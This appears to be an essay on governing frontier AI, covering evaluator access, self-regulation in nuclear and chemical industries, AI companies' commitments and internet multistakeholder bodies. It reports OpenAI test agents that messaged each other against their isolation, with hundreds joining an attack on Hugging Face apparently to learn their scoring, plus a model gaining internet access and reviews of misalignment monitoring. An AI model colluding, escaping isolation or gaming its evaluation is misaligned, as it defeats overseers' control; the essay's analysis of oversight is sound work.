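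Naming people works better for a small pilot than for a worldwide network, where dozens of bodies may each believe that another is responsible for a problem. It also depends on the company staying in the pilot. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a developer facing an order to stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. They think lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need legislation.

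The partners also need a rule for settling disagreements, such as when the institutes want to publish a report of an incident and the company objects. Whoever applies that rule is leading on that question. The partners could give the decision to a different body for each stage, but they need to write down which one before the first dispute.

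## Who can get access to the models and judge the results

How much access a tester needs depends on what the test is for. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot will explain how to pick a lock, but finding out why a model cheats on its tasks may take records of how the company trained it, which companies rarely show to outsiders. Supporters of industry leadership say that only developers can see enough of a frontier model to run a meaningful test, which is more plausible for the second kind of test than the first.

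### What each kind of access allows

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. It may get any of five kinds of access.

| Access | What the evaluator can find out | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the model behaves for ordinary customers | What it could do if somebody got past the safeguards |
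| Model with safeguards off | The most dangerous things testers can get it to do | Abilities that the tests are too easy or too narrow to reveal |
| Internal documents | Whether the company's safety argument fits its unpublished evidence | Anything the company left out of the documents |
| Staff | How the company produced its evidence, and what its researchers doubt | Anything the staff don't know or won't say |
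| Training records | Whether a particular part of training taught the model to misbehave | How the model will behave after more training |

Evaluators don't always get access to the model, internal documents and developers together. They may read a long internal report without using the model, or test the model without meeting anyone who trained it.

Access also achieves little without a hard enough test. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before deployment through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. METR wanted a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, so it tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR couldn't set a limit without writing harder tasks. METR still judged, partly from past trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic,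 that the model probably couldn't reliably complete frontier research projects lasting several weeks on its own.

### A state body tests OpenAI's models

Britain's AI Security Institute says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. Its hardest hacking test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

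In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute reports that it tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, including a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released. The institute had planted a weak path in its earlier test networks for models to find. This time it planted none, because it wanted to know whether a model could discover its own way in.

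GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cyber rating for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and the institute said the results supported it. The institute also named the models, which it and its partners had mostly avoided doing in their joint tests. However, OpenAI had already judged its model dangerous, so the case doesn't show what would happen if the institute reached a more alarming conclusion than the company.

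The institute disclosed that a setup error had given the models more access at the start than it intended, so the perfect score may overstate what they could do from the planned starting point. Repeating the test without the error would show how much it mattered. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network, and that the result doesn't mean a user of the public version could break into a real company.

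Irregular, a private evaluator, had already found a similar jump in ability with different tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate for the model on hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. Private evaluators can therefore run demanding hacking tests too, although few can ask a national cyber agency to check their work.

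### Checking Anthropic's safety argument

A hacking test can show what a model can do, but a company's claim that its models are safe also depends on how they are likely to behave. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assessed the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if the company was wrong. It rated the risk of catastrophe as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

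Three METR researchers reviewed this argument in October, relying entirely on the internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and they kept all their conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. So if Anthropic used the same methods on a much more capable model and again found a low risk, the finding would be far less reassuring.

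The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report. Those examples made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report could easily have trusted it too much.

Companies sometimes reveal problems that outsiders could hardly have found. The Risk Report disclosed that for about eleven months Anthropic had not run its bioweapon filters on contractors' chats with its models. A tester using the public product would have had no reason to suspect this. Supporters of industry-run experiments can fairly cite it as a problem only insiders could see, but insiders were also in charge throughout those months.

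In October, Anthropic gave evaluators much deeper access. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact sensitive details.

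METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't see enough of the evidence to decide whether they share METR's doubt.

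Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evidence about risk should be public because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can vouch for private accounts because accountants broadly agree on how to count money. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. Publishing everything would expose trade secrets and might help attackers, but Anthropic could at least show the redacted evidence to a second evaluator and let it publish its own verdict.

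### Investigating the July attack

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

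OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed on seven questions with the team, including one it had asked to add. The team agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes would help. The team couldn't question the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems, but it could request data and interview staff. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and let the team quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning. It paid no fee, but gave the team about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis.

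Within those limits, OpenAI was generous. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had received nearly 1,200 more. Some of these overlapped with the first set, and together they covered the great majority of the agents on the message board. The investigators learned only then that a label they had taken for a phase of a project was an agent's name. They would probably have published that mistake if they had stopped after two days.

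The investigators acknowledge that they depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and say this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of access wouldn't have to worry about whether companies would keep inviting outsiders in.

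Finding what in training caused the attack matters most for preventing another. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address that cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI is far better placed than any outsider to answer these questions, which supports the case for industry. But outsiders are at a disadvantage partly because OpenAI chose not to give the investigators more time and the relevant records. Skill is also a problem, since the investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that made mistakes.

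### Who got to use Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking, and instead chose who could use it. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access, but that CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, did not. The White House was still negotiating. Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested the model and found that it completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No model had completed the attack before.

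Anthropic, a private company, let a foreign government test a model that America's cyber defence agency couldn't use. It may have had good reasons, but any agency or hospital it left out had no official body to appeal to.

The restriction still has some merit. Anthropic could act immediately, without waiting for a law, and it gave up sales to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes Amodei defending the company's record on costly safety decisions, in which he includes the delay.

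One company can't restrict a capability for long if its rivals are close behind. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the British institute soon found similar hacking ability in an OpenAI model. OpenAI was also offering governments a specialised cyber model while they waited for Anthropic's. To keep such a capability from attackers for longer, the leading developers would have to agree on who should get it first, or governments would have to decide for them.

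### Permission or a legal right

In all these cases, the developer agreed to give the evaluators access. Even Britain's institute began without the legal power to demand access to models. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't make their supervisors leave.

Gyges (2026) makes this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and adds that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed such ties. It can still publish criticism, as its reports on Anthropic show, but it can't make the company respond. More evaluators would help a little. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, though Anthropic chose them too.

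Legally required access would prevent a company from withdrawing after a bad result. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses. But companies under legal pressure may hand over only what the law requires. OpenAI's researchers volunteered explanations and extra data that a defensive legal department might have withheld. A sensible policy would require a minimum by law and encourage companies to go further.

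Industry could arrange voluntary access across borders fastest, by writing a standard contract for developers in every country to sign. A charity could negotiate similar terms with several companies and would be a more credible judge than industry. METR came close to this when it assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But all four companies are American, and any of them could refuse to take part again.

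Only governments can require access, and their reach abroad is uneven. The EU can put pressure on a foreign developer that wants to sell a model in Europe, but it has much less leverage over a model the developer uses only internally. Access to internal models is important, since the main model in the July attack was internal and Anthropic's Risk Report covered another that the company doesn't plan to release. The government of the country where the developer works is best placed to demand this access. For most of the leading companies that is the United States, where the White House has so far relied on a voluntary testing framework. The White House decided not to release that framework publicly, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

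A government could require AI developers in its own country to give it access to their models, then invite foreign institutes and an independent charity to join the inspection. American officials would probably keep some hacking and weapons tests to themselves, but they could share much of the rest. China would have to make the same offer for Chinese developers, because no foreign government can easily force a Chinese company to give access to a model it has never released.

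## Whether companies keep rules they write for themselves

Developers decide how much access most outside evaluators get, so the case for industry leadership depends partly on whether companies keep promises that cost them money. There are only a few years of evidence on this from frontier AI. There is much more from the nuclear power and chemical industries, because companies in both wrote rules for themselves after a disaster and researchers have since studied the results.

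### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry that it should set and police its own standards, higher than the law required. The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company running a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had belonged to it ever since.

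INPO sends a team to inspect each plant against standards that often exceed the legal minimum. Around 1990, a team came about every 17 months. Many of the inspectors are engineers on loan from other plants, who know where operators are tempted to cut corners. The team briefs the company's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a numerical rating and later checks whether the company has fixed the problems.

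INPO keeps these ratings confidential because it thinks staff will be franker if the public can't read the results. But the companies' joint insurer sees the reports, and James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates and pressure from the rest of the industry among the reasons INPO works. If a company ignores a serious finding, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, this pressure can lead to a shutdown or a change of leadership. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company, which would make insurance hard to get, but by 2007 it had never needed to do so.

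INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency that can fine a company or close its plant. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, presents INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation, but he has also called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what he meant. INPO criticised its management for years with little effect, until the NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

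In the early 1980s a typical American plant ran at 63% of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant ran at above 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, damage that both organisations had missed despite years of inspections.

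INPO's confidentiality can keep the public from learning about safety problems. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an investigation for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. But about twelve times in two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the companies privately. In one case, people living near the plants may not have heard about problems with a type of relief valve that the companies knew about. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its own notice every time.

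The two organisations still work side by side, and together they prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

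Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing waste, but not by any particular amount, so in theory a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the rules, though one of its board members had described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It hadn't expelled anyone when Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

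King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

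Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Their study therefore provides no evidence that the programme sped up members' improvement, though it doesn't prove that the programme slowed it. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts while doing no better than its competitors.

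Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out a weakness in this comparison. Companies that found pollution hard to reduce may have joined to get help, and few companies changed their membership status during the study. They tried to correct for this by using factors that affected a company's decision to join but not the pollution of the plant being studied. In the version published in 2013, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

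The same economists found better results on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66. Both estimates suggest that the programme reduced accidents. Members may have worked harder to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions because explosions get more news coverage.

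The industry answered its critics by adding outside checks. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, Duke University's student newspaper, that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member needed third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

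These certifiers mainly examined how companies managed safety, and a company can have excellent written procedures and still pollute. The same problem could arise under the proposal by Nguyen and colleagues to certify an AI developer's testing process instead of each model. The certificate would mean more if it also depended on results, such as how often the company's monitoring had missed a serious incident.

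### Sanctions, shared accidents and the shadow of the state

The two older industries had different reasons to obey their own rules, and frontier AI resembles chemicals more than nuclear power.

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Engineers from other plants, plus government inspectors | The companies themselves, then outside certifiers | Mostly the developers and evaluators they invite |
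| Cost of a bad result | Higher premiums, pressure from other companies, possible closure | Gentle pressure from the association | Mostly bad publicity, with fines in some places |
| Effect of one company's accident on the others | Could threaten the whole industry | Large after Bhopal | Uncertain, since rivals might gain its customers |
| Competition among members | Limited | Strong | Very strong |

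King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties, and that "informed outsiders" should administer them. INPO could call on such an outsider, the NRC. It has twice shown the NRC its findings about a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The chemical association was less able to punish companies, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may penalise one another. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have the same problem without a public supervisor.

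Nuclear companies also had good reason to care about one another's safety. INPO's founding chairman said that after Three Mile Island, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 to test whether chemical companies were in a similar position. They found that one company's accident hurt other chemical companies' share prices. The damage grew after Bhopal and shrank after Responsible Care began.

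Responsible Care seems to have protected the chemical industry's reputation without making its members cut pollution faster. A company worried mainly about its reputation can improve its conduct or its publicity, and publicity may be cheaper if outsiders can't measure the conduct. AI companies may face this choice more often than chemical companies, which had to report their emissions to the government.

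The threat of legislation, known as the shadow of the state, works best when a company expects its own conduct to affect whether the law passes. Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI developer $50 million, while a new law would cost it $400 million. The safeguard pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of the law by at least 12.5 percentage points. If sixteen companies have made the same promise, one company's effort is unlikely to change the odds that much, so each may leave the work to the others. The threat is stronger when there are few companies, or when the government can punish only the company that broke its promise, as the NRC could.

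A study that compares members with non-members can miss the effect of this threat, because fear of a new law may lead both groups to improve. But King and Lenox found that after 1989 non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members continued at their old pace. They suggest that Responsible Care may have shifted critics' attention to non-members. If so, joining partly protected members from the pressure that was supposed to make them improve.

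The evidence therefore favours self-regulation as an addition to public enforcement. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill gave the oil industry similar advice in testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee. For AI, public enforcement is harder to count on. An essay in Just Security, written before the EU finished its AI Act, said the tragedy of AI governance is that those with the most power to regulate have the least interest in doing so. The EU has since passed the Act, and California now requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the threat of enforcement against a company that breaks an international promise still varies widely between countries.

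### What AI companies promised in Washington and Seoul

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased models from theft and reporting publicly on what their models could do. They were supposed to last until laws covered the same subjects, but nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

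In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later checked whether the companies had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had hired outsiders to attack its model or offered rewards for reporting flaws. Two researchers independently scored all sixteen companies, using only what each had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

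The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. This doesn't show that joining the Forum made them behave better, because they are also the companies with the most money and the most to disclose.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores they describe fit the lower figure. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security measures secret. But for each of the three security questions, at least one company could publicly answer yes, so the others could probably have said more.

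These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company may keep a promise without telling anyone, or get credit for something it would have done anyway. For example, all sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. Wang and colleagues recommend writing future promises more precisely and asking each company to report within six months on how it has fulfilled them.

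Companies made more demanding commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

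By the end of 2025 METR had counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind, which left out at least eight of the twenty signatories. The count measures only whether a company wrote a policy. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety information about it. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and no independent body was responsible for settling the dispute.

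In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight leading developers on a broader range of safety practices and gave none of them more than a C+. The institute campaigns for much stricter limits on AI, so its standards are higher than the ones companies agreed to.

### Pauses and a withdrawn pledge in 2026

A promise to stop development is the hardest for a company to keep. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready for them. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world may become less safe if careful developers stop while others continue. It also planned to publish regular reports on the risks from its models.

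Anthropic's decision is strong evidence that a company's own rules may not last under competition. The company could remove its strictest promise without asking anyone, although the change is hard to reconcile with the commitments it signed in Seoul. But the decision doesn't prove that Anthropic became more careless, since it changed the rule openly instead of quietly breaking it, and its new risk reports gave METR something specific to criticise. A promise to pause if the other leading developers also paused might have lasted longer, which is a reason for companies to write such rules together.

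OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On 18 August, a few weeks after its test agents attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

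These pauses are evidence that a leading developer can stop alone despite competition. But they were short, and both followed failures. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to regain control of its systems. A harder test would be a months-long pause over a danger that had not yet caused any damage, while a rival prepared to release a better model. The August pause didn't prevent the September failure, so an outside check before OpenAI resumed work might have been useful.

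In early December *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses that the companies said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they didn't announce a pause.

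The companies had not promised to stop such research, so the request tested government pressure more than self-regulation. Even so, both companies had told the government what they found and tightened their controls without a public order. It is unclear from their statement whether they refused the agency's request, were still negotiating or had accepted part of it privately. A confidential request was a poor way to get a pause that outsiders could verify, if that was what the government wanted.

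## Whether multistakeholder bodies have made technology rules that hold

American nuclear companies obeyed their own safety rules partly because a public regulator could close their plants. Supporters of shared leadership want governments, campaigners and independent experts to help write the rules as well as enforce them. The best evidence on this approach comes from the internet. Mixed groups have run its technical systems for decades, and people later tried similar methods on privacy, censorship and terrorism.

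A rule holds if most of the organisations it covers still follow it years later, even when they lose something by doing so. The table compares five attempts.

| Body | Who led | Who could block | How a text became a rule | Why anyone obeyed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Engineers, mostly from companies | Anyone with a sound objection that nobody had answered | Chairs judged consensus, then senior engineers approved | Products that ignored it often couldn't connect | Standards that mainly helped other people spread slowly |
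| ICANN | A mixed board, under US supervision until 2016 | The board and, since 2016, its main constituencies acting together | Board vote, then contracts | Almost everyone uses the same directory of internet names | Slow response to privacy law |
| Do Not Track | A web standards body | In practice, either side | It never did | Nobody had to | Advertisers and privacy groups couldn't agree |
| Global Network Initiative | Companies, rights groups, investors and academics | A board drawn from all four | Companies accepted it on joining | Reputation, and support against governments | Outsiders can't see most of the evidence |
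| Christchurch Call and its industry partner | Two governments, then large platforms | Governments over their pledges, platforms over their own rules | Voluntary pledges and company policies | Public anger and the threat of law | Videos spread on other sites |

### Engineers who don't vote

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data. Anyone can join its mailing lists and debate drafts without paying or becoming a member. Participants officially speak for themselves, although most active participants work for technology companies.

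In 1992 the engineer Dave Clark gave the IETF its motto: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." Resnick (2014) explains rough consensus in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*. The chair of a working group asks whether the group has dealt with each objection, instead of counting supporters. A hundred supporters may not be enough if five engineers have found a serious flaw and nobody can answer their objection. But an idea with only five supporters can still pass if its hundred opponents keep repeating an objection that the group has already answered. Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an idea, which gives a sense of the room without a vote count. Resnick worried that the IETF's practice was becoming hard to distinguish from voting.

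"Running code" means engineers give more weight to a working program than to a theory about what would work. But one participant on the IETF mailing list warned in 2013 that people could write a barely usable program and then claim it proved them right.

An IETF encryption standard held despite objections from a powerful industry. In 2016 a group representing American banks asked the IETF to keep an old feature in TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic. The feature helped banks inspect traffic inside their own data centres, but it also let anyone who stole a server's key decrypt traffic recorded earlier. The IETF removed it and published the new version in 2018. Supporters of inspection then got a European standards body to publish a variant that allowed it, but this made little difference to the public web because the main browsers and many large websites had already adopted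 the IETF's version.

Nobody fined the banks or ordered the browser makers to comply. A browser and a website must support a common encryption method to connect securely, so each company that adopts a standard gives others a reason to follow.

The IETF has less influence when a company can ignore a standard and still connect to the internet. In the 1990s it published IPv6, a new system of internet addresses, because the old addresses were going to run out. About thirty years later, only around half of Google's users connect through IPv6, since network operators found ways to share the old addresses. In 2000 the IETF recommended that networks block outgoing traffic that carries forged return addresses, which attackers use to knock websites offline. Filtering costs a network money and mostly protects others, and many networks never did it.

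A rule against releasing a dangerous AI model is more like the filtering recommendation than like TLS. A developer that delays a release loses sales, and the people protected by the delay may never know they were in danger.

### ICANN and the end of American supervision

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the top level of the internet's naming system. When somebody types an address ending in .org or .ke, their computer uses a master directory, called the root, to find who keeps the records for that ending. Nearly every network in the world uses the same root.

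The US government had paid for the early management of the domain name system, and in the late 1990s it wanted to hand the work to a private body. ICANN's founders set it up as a Californian non-profit in 1998, and it signed an agreement with the US Department of Commerce that November. Under a later contract, American officials still had to authorise changes to the root zone.

ICANN's board has sixteen voting directors. A nominating committee chooses half, and groups representing domain businesses, national registries, address registries and ordinary users choose some of the others. Governments advise the board through a committee but have no vote, though their advice can still be hard to resist. In 2012 Amazon applied to run addresses ending in .amazon. Brazil and Peru objected, the governments' committee advised ICANN to reject the application, and the board did so in 2014. An independent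 panel ruled in 2017 that the board should have examined for itself whether the governments had good reasons for their advice. After further talks failed, the board let Amazon proceed in 2019.

In March 2014, less than a year after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, the US government announced that it would give up its role on certain conditions. The replacement had to have broad support, preserve the multistakeholder model, keep the naming system secure and reliable, serve its customers worldwide and keep the internet open. The United States also said it would reject any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in charge.

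ICANN's constituencies spent two years on a plan for the transfer. They worried that nobody could restrain the board without American supervision, so they demanded new powers as a condition. The board opposed a version that would have made the community ICANN's sole legal member, and the two sides settled on a weaker one. Five groups, including the governments' committee, can now act together to reject budgets and bylaw changes, remove individual directors or dismiss the entire board. Independent panels can make binding rulings on whether ICANN has broken its bylaws. If no government on the committee objects to a piece of advice, the board needs a 60% vote to reject it. The American contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge refused a last-minute request from four states to stop the transfer.

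ICANN is the clearest case of a multistakeholder body taking over from a government and continuing to work. But unlike any AI body, it started with the advantage of controlling entries in a directory that everyone already used. This lets it write its rules into the contracts of companies that want to sell domain names. A registry could leave, but most of the world could then no longer find its addresses.

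Governments still put pressure on ICANN. In April 2020 it refused to approve the sale of the organisation that runs .org to an investment firm, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to refuse. For years, ICANN's contracts also made registrars publish the names and contact details of people who registered domains, despite warnings from European privacy regulators. ICANN changed this only when it had to, adopting an emergency measure in May 2018, eight days before the EU's new data protection law took effect. The permanent policy didn't take full effect until 2025.

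### Do Not Track

Advertising companies record which websites people visit to target advertisements at them. In 2007 American privacy groups proposed a national Do Not Track list, similar to the one that lets people refuse telemarketing calls. The idea became a browser setting that, when turned on, would ask every website the user visited not to track them.

Browsers could easily send a "Do Not Track" message, but nobody had agreed what a website should do when it received one. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, convened advertisers, browser makers, academics and privacy groups to decide. By March 2014 they had held 105 conference calls and eight face-to-face meetings, and they still hadn't settled what "tracking" meant. For *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (2014), Tene and Hughes interviewed participants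 to find out why.

Many privacy advocates objected to companies collecting people's browsing histories at all, while advertisers wanted to keep collecting data but would accept limits on its use. In July 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance, the main industry coalition, proposed restricting how companies kept the exact addresses of pages a person had visited. Companies could still have recorded a presumed interest, such as travel, according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013). The group negotiating the Do Not Track standard rejected the proposal.

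They also disagreed about facts. A Yahoo representative argued that scrambling a user's identifying code was enough to separate the data from a real person. Two computer scientists, Edward Felten of Princeton and Jonathan Mayer of Stanford, replied that the data was still personal if somebody could link it back to that person. Tene and Hughes report that Mayer complained that the W3C had no way to settle technical disputes like this one.

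The group's procedures made agreement harder. Like the IETF, the W3C aimed for consensus, and at an early workshop people hummed to show which definition of tracking they preferred. One participant found it absurd to settle a question worth billions of dollars by who hummed louder. Later the group took some votes online. Mayer told Tene and Hughes that the rules depended on when and whom you asked. When one chair tried to force a decision, people on both sides questioned his authority to do it.

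Money affected who could take part. Large companies paid more than $68,000 to belong to the W3C, and large charities paid $7,900. The chairs admitted seven invited experts for free, including three privacy advocates, but the experts volunteered their time while companies paid lawyers and lobbyists to attend. Mayer thought the advertising industry sent so many people mainly to prevent any agreement it disliked. Tene and Hughes caution against treating industry as a single bloc, since some companies worried more about a rival gaining an advantage than about the privacy groups.

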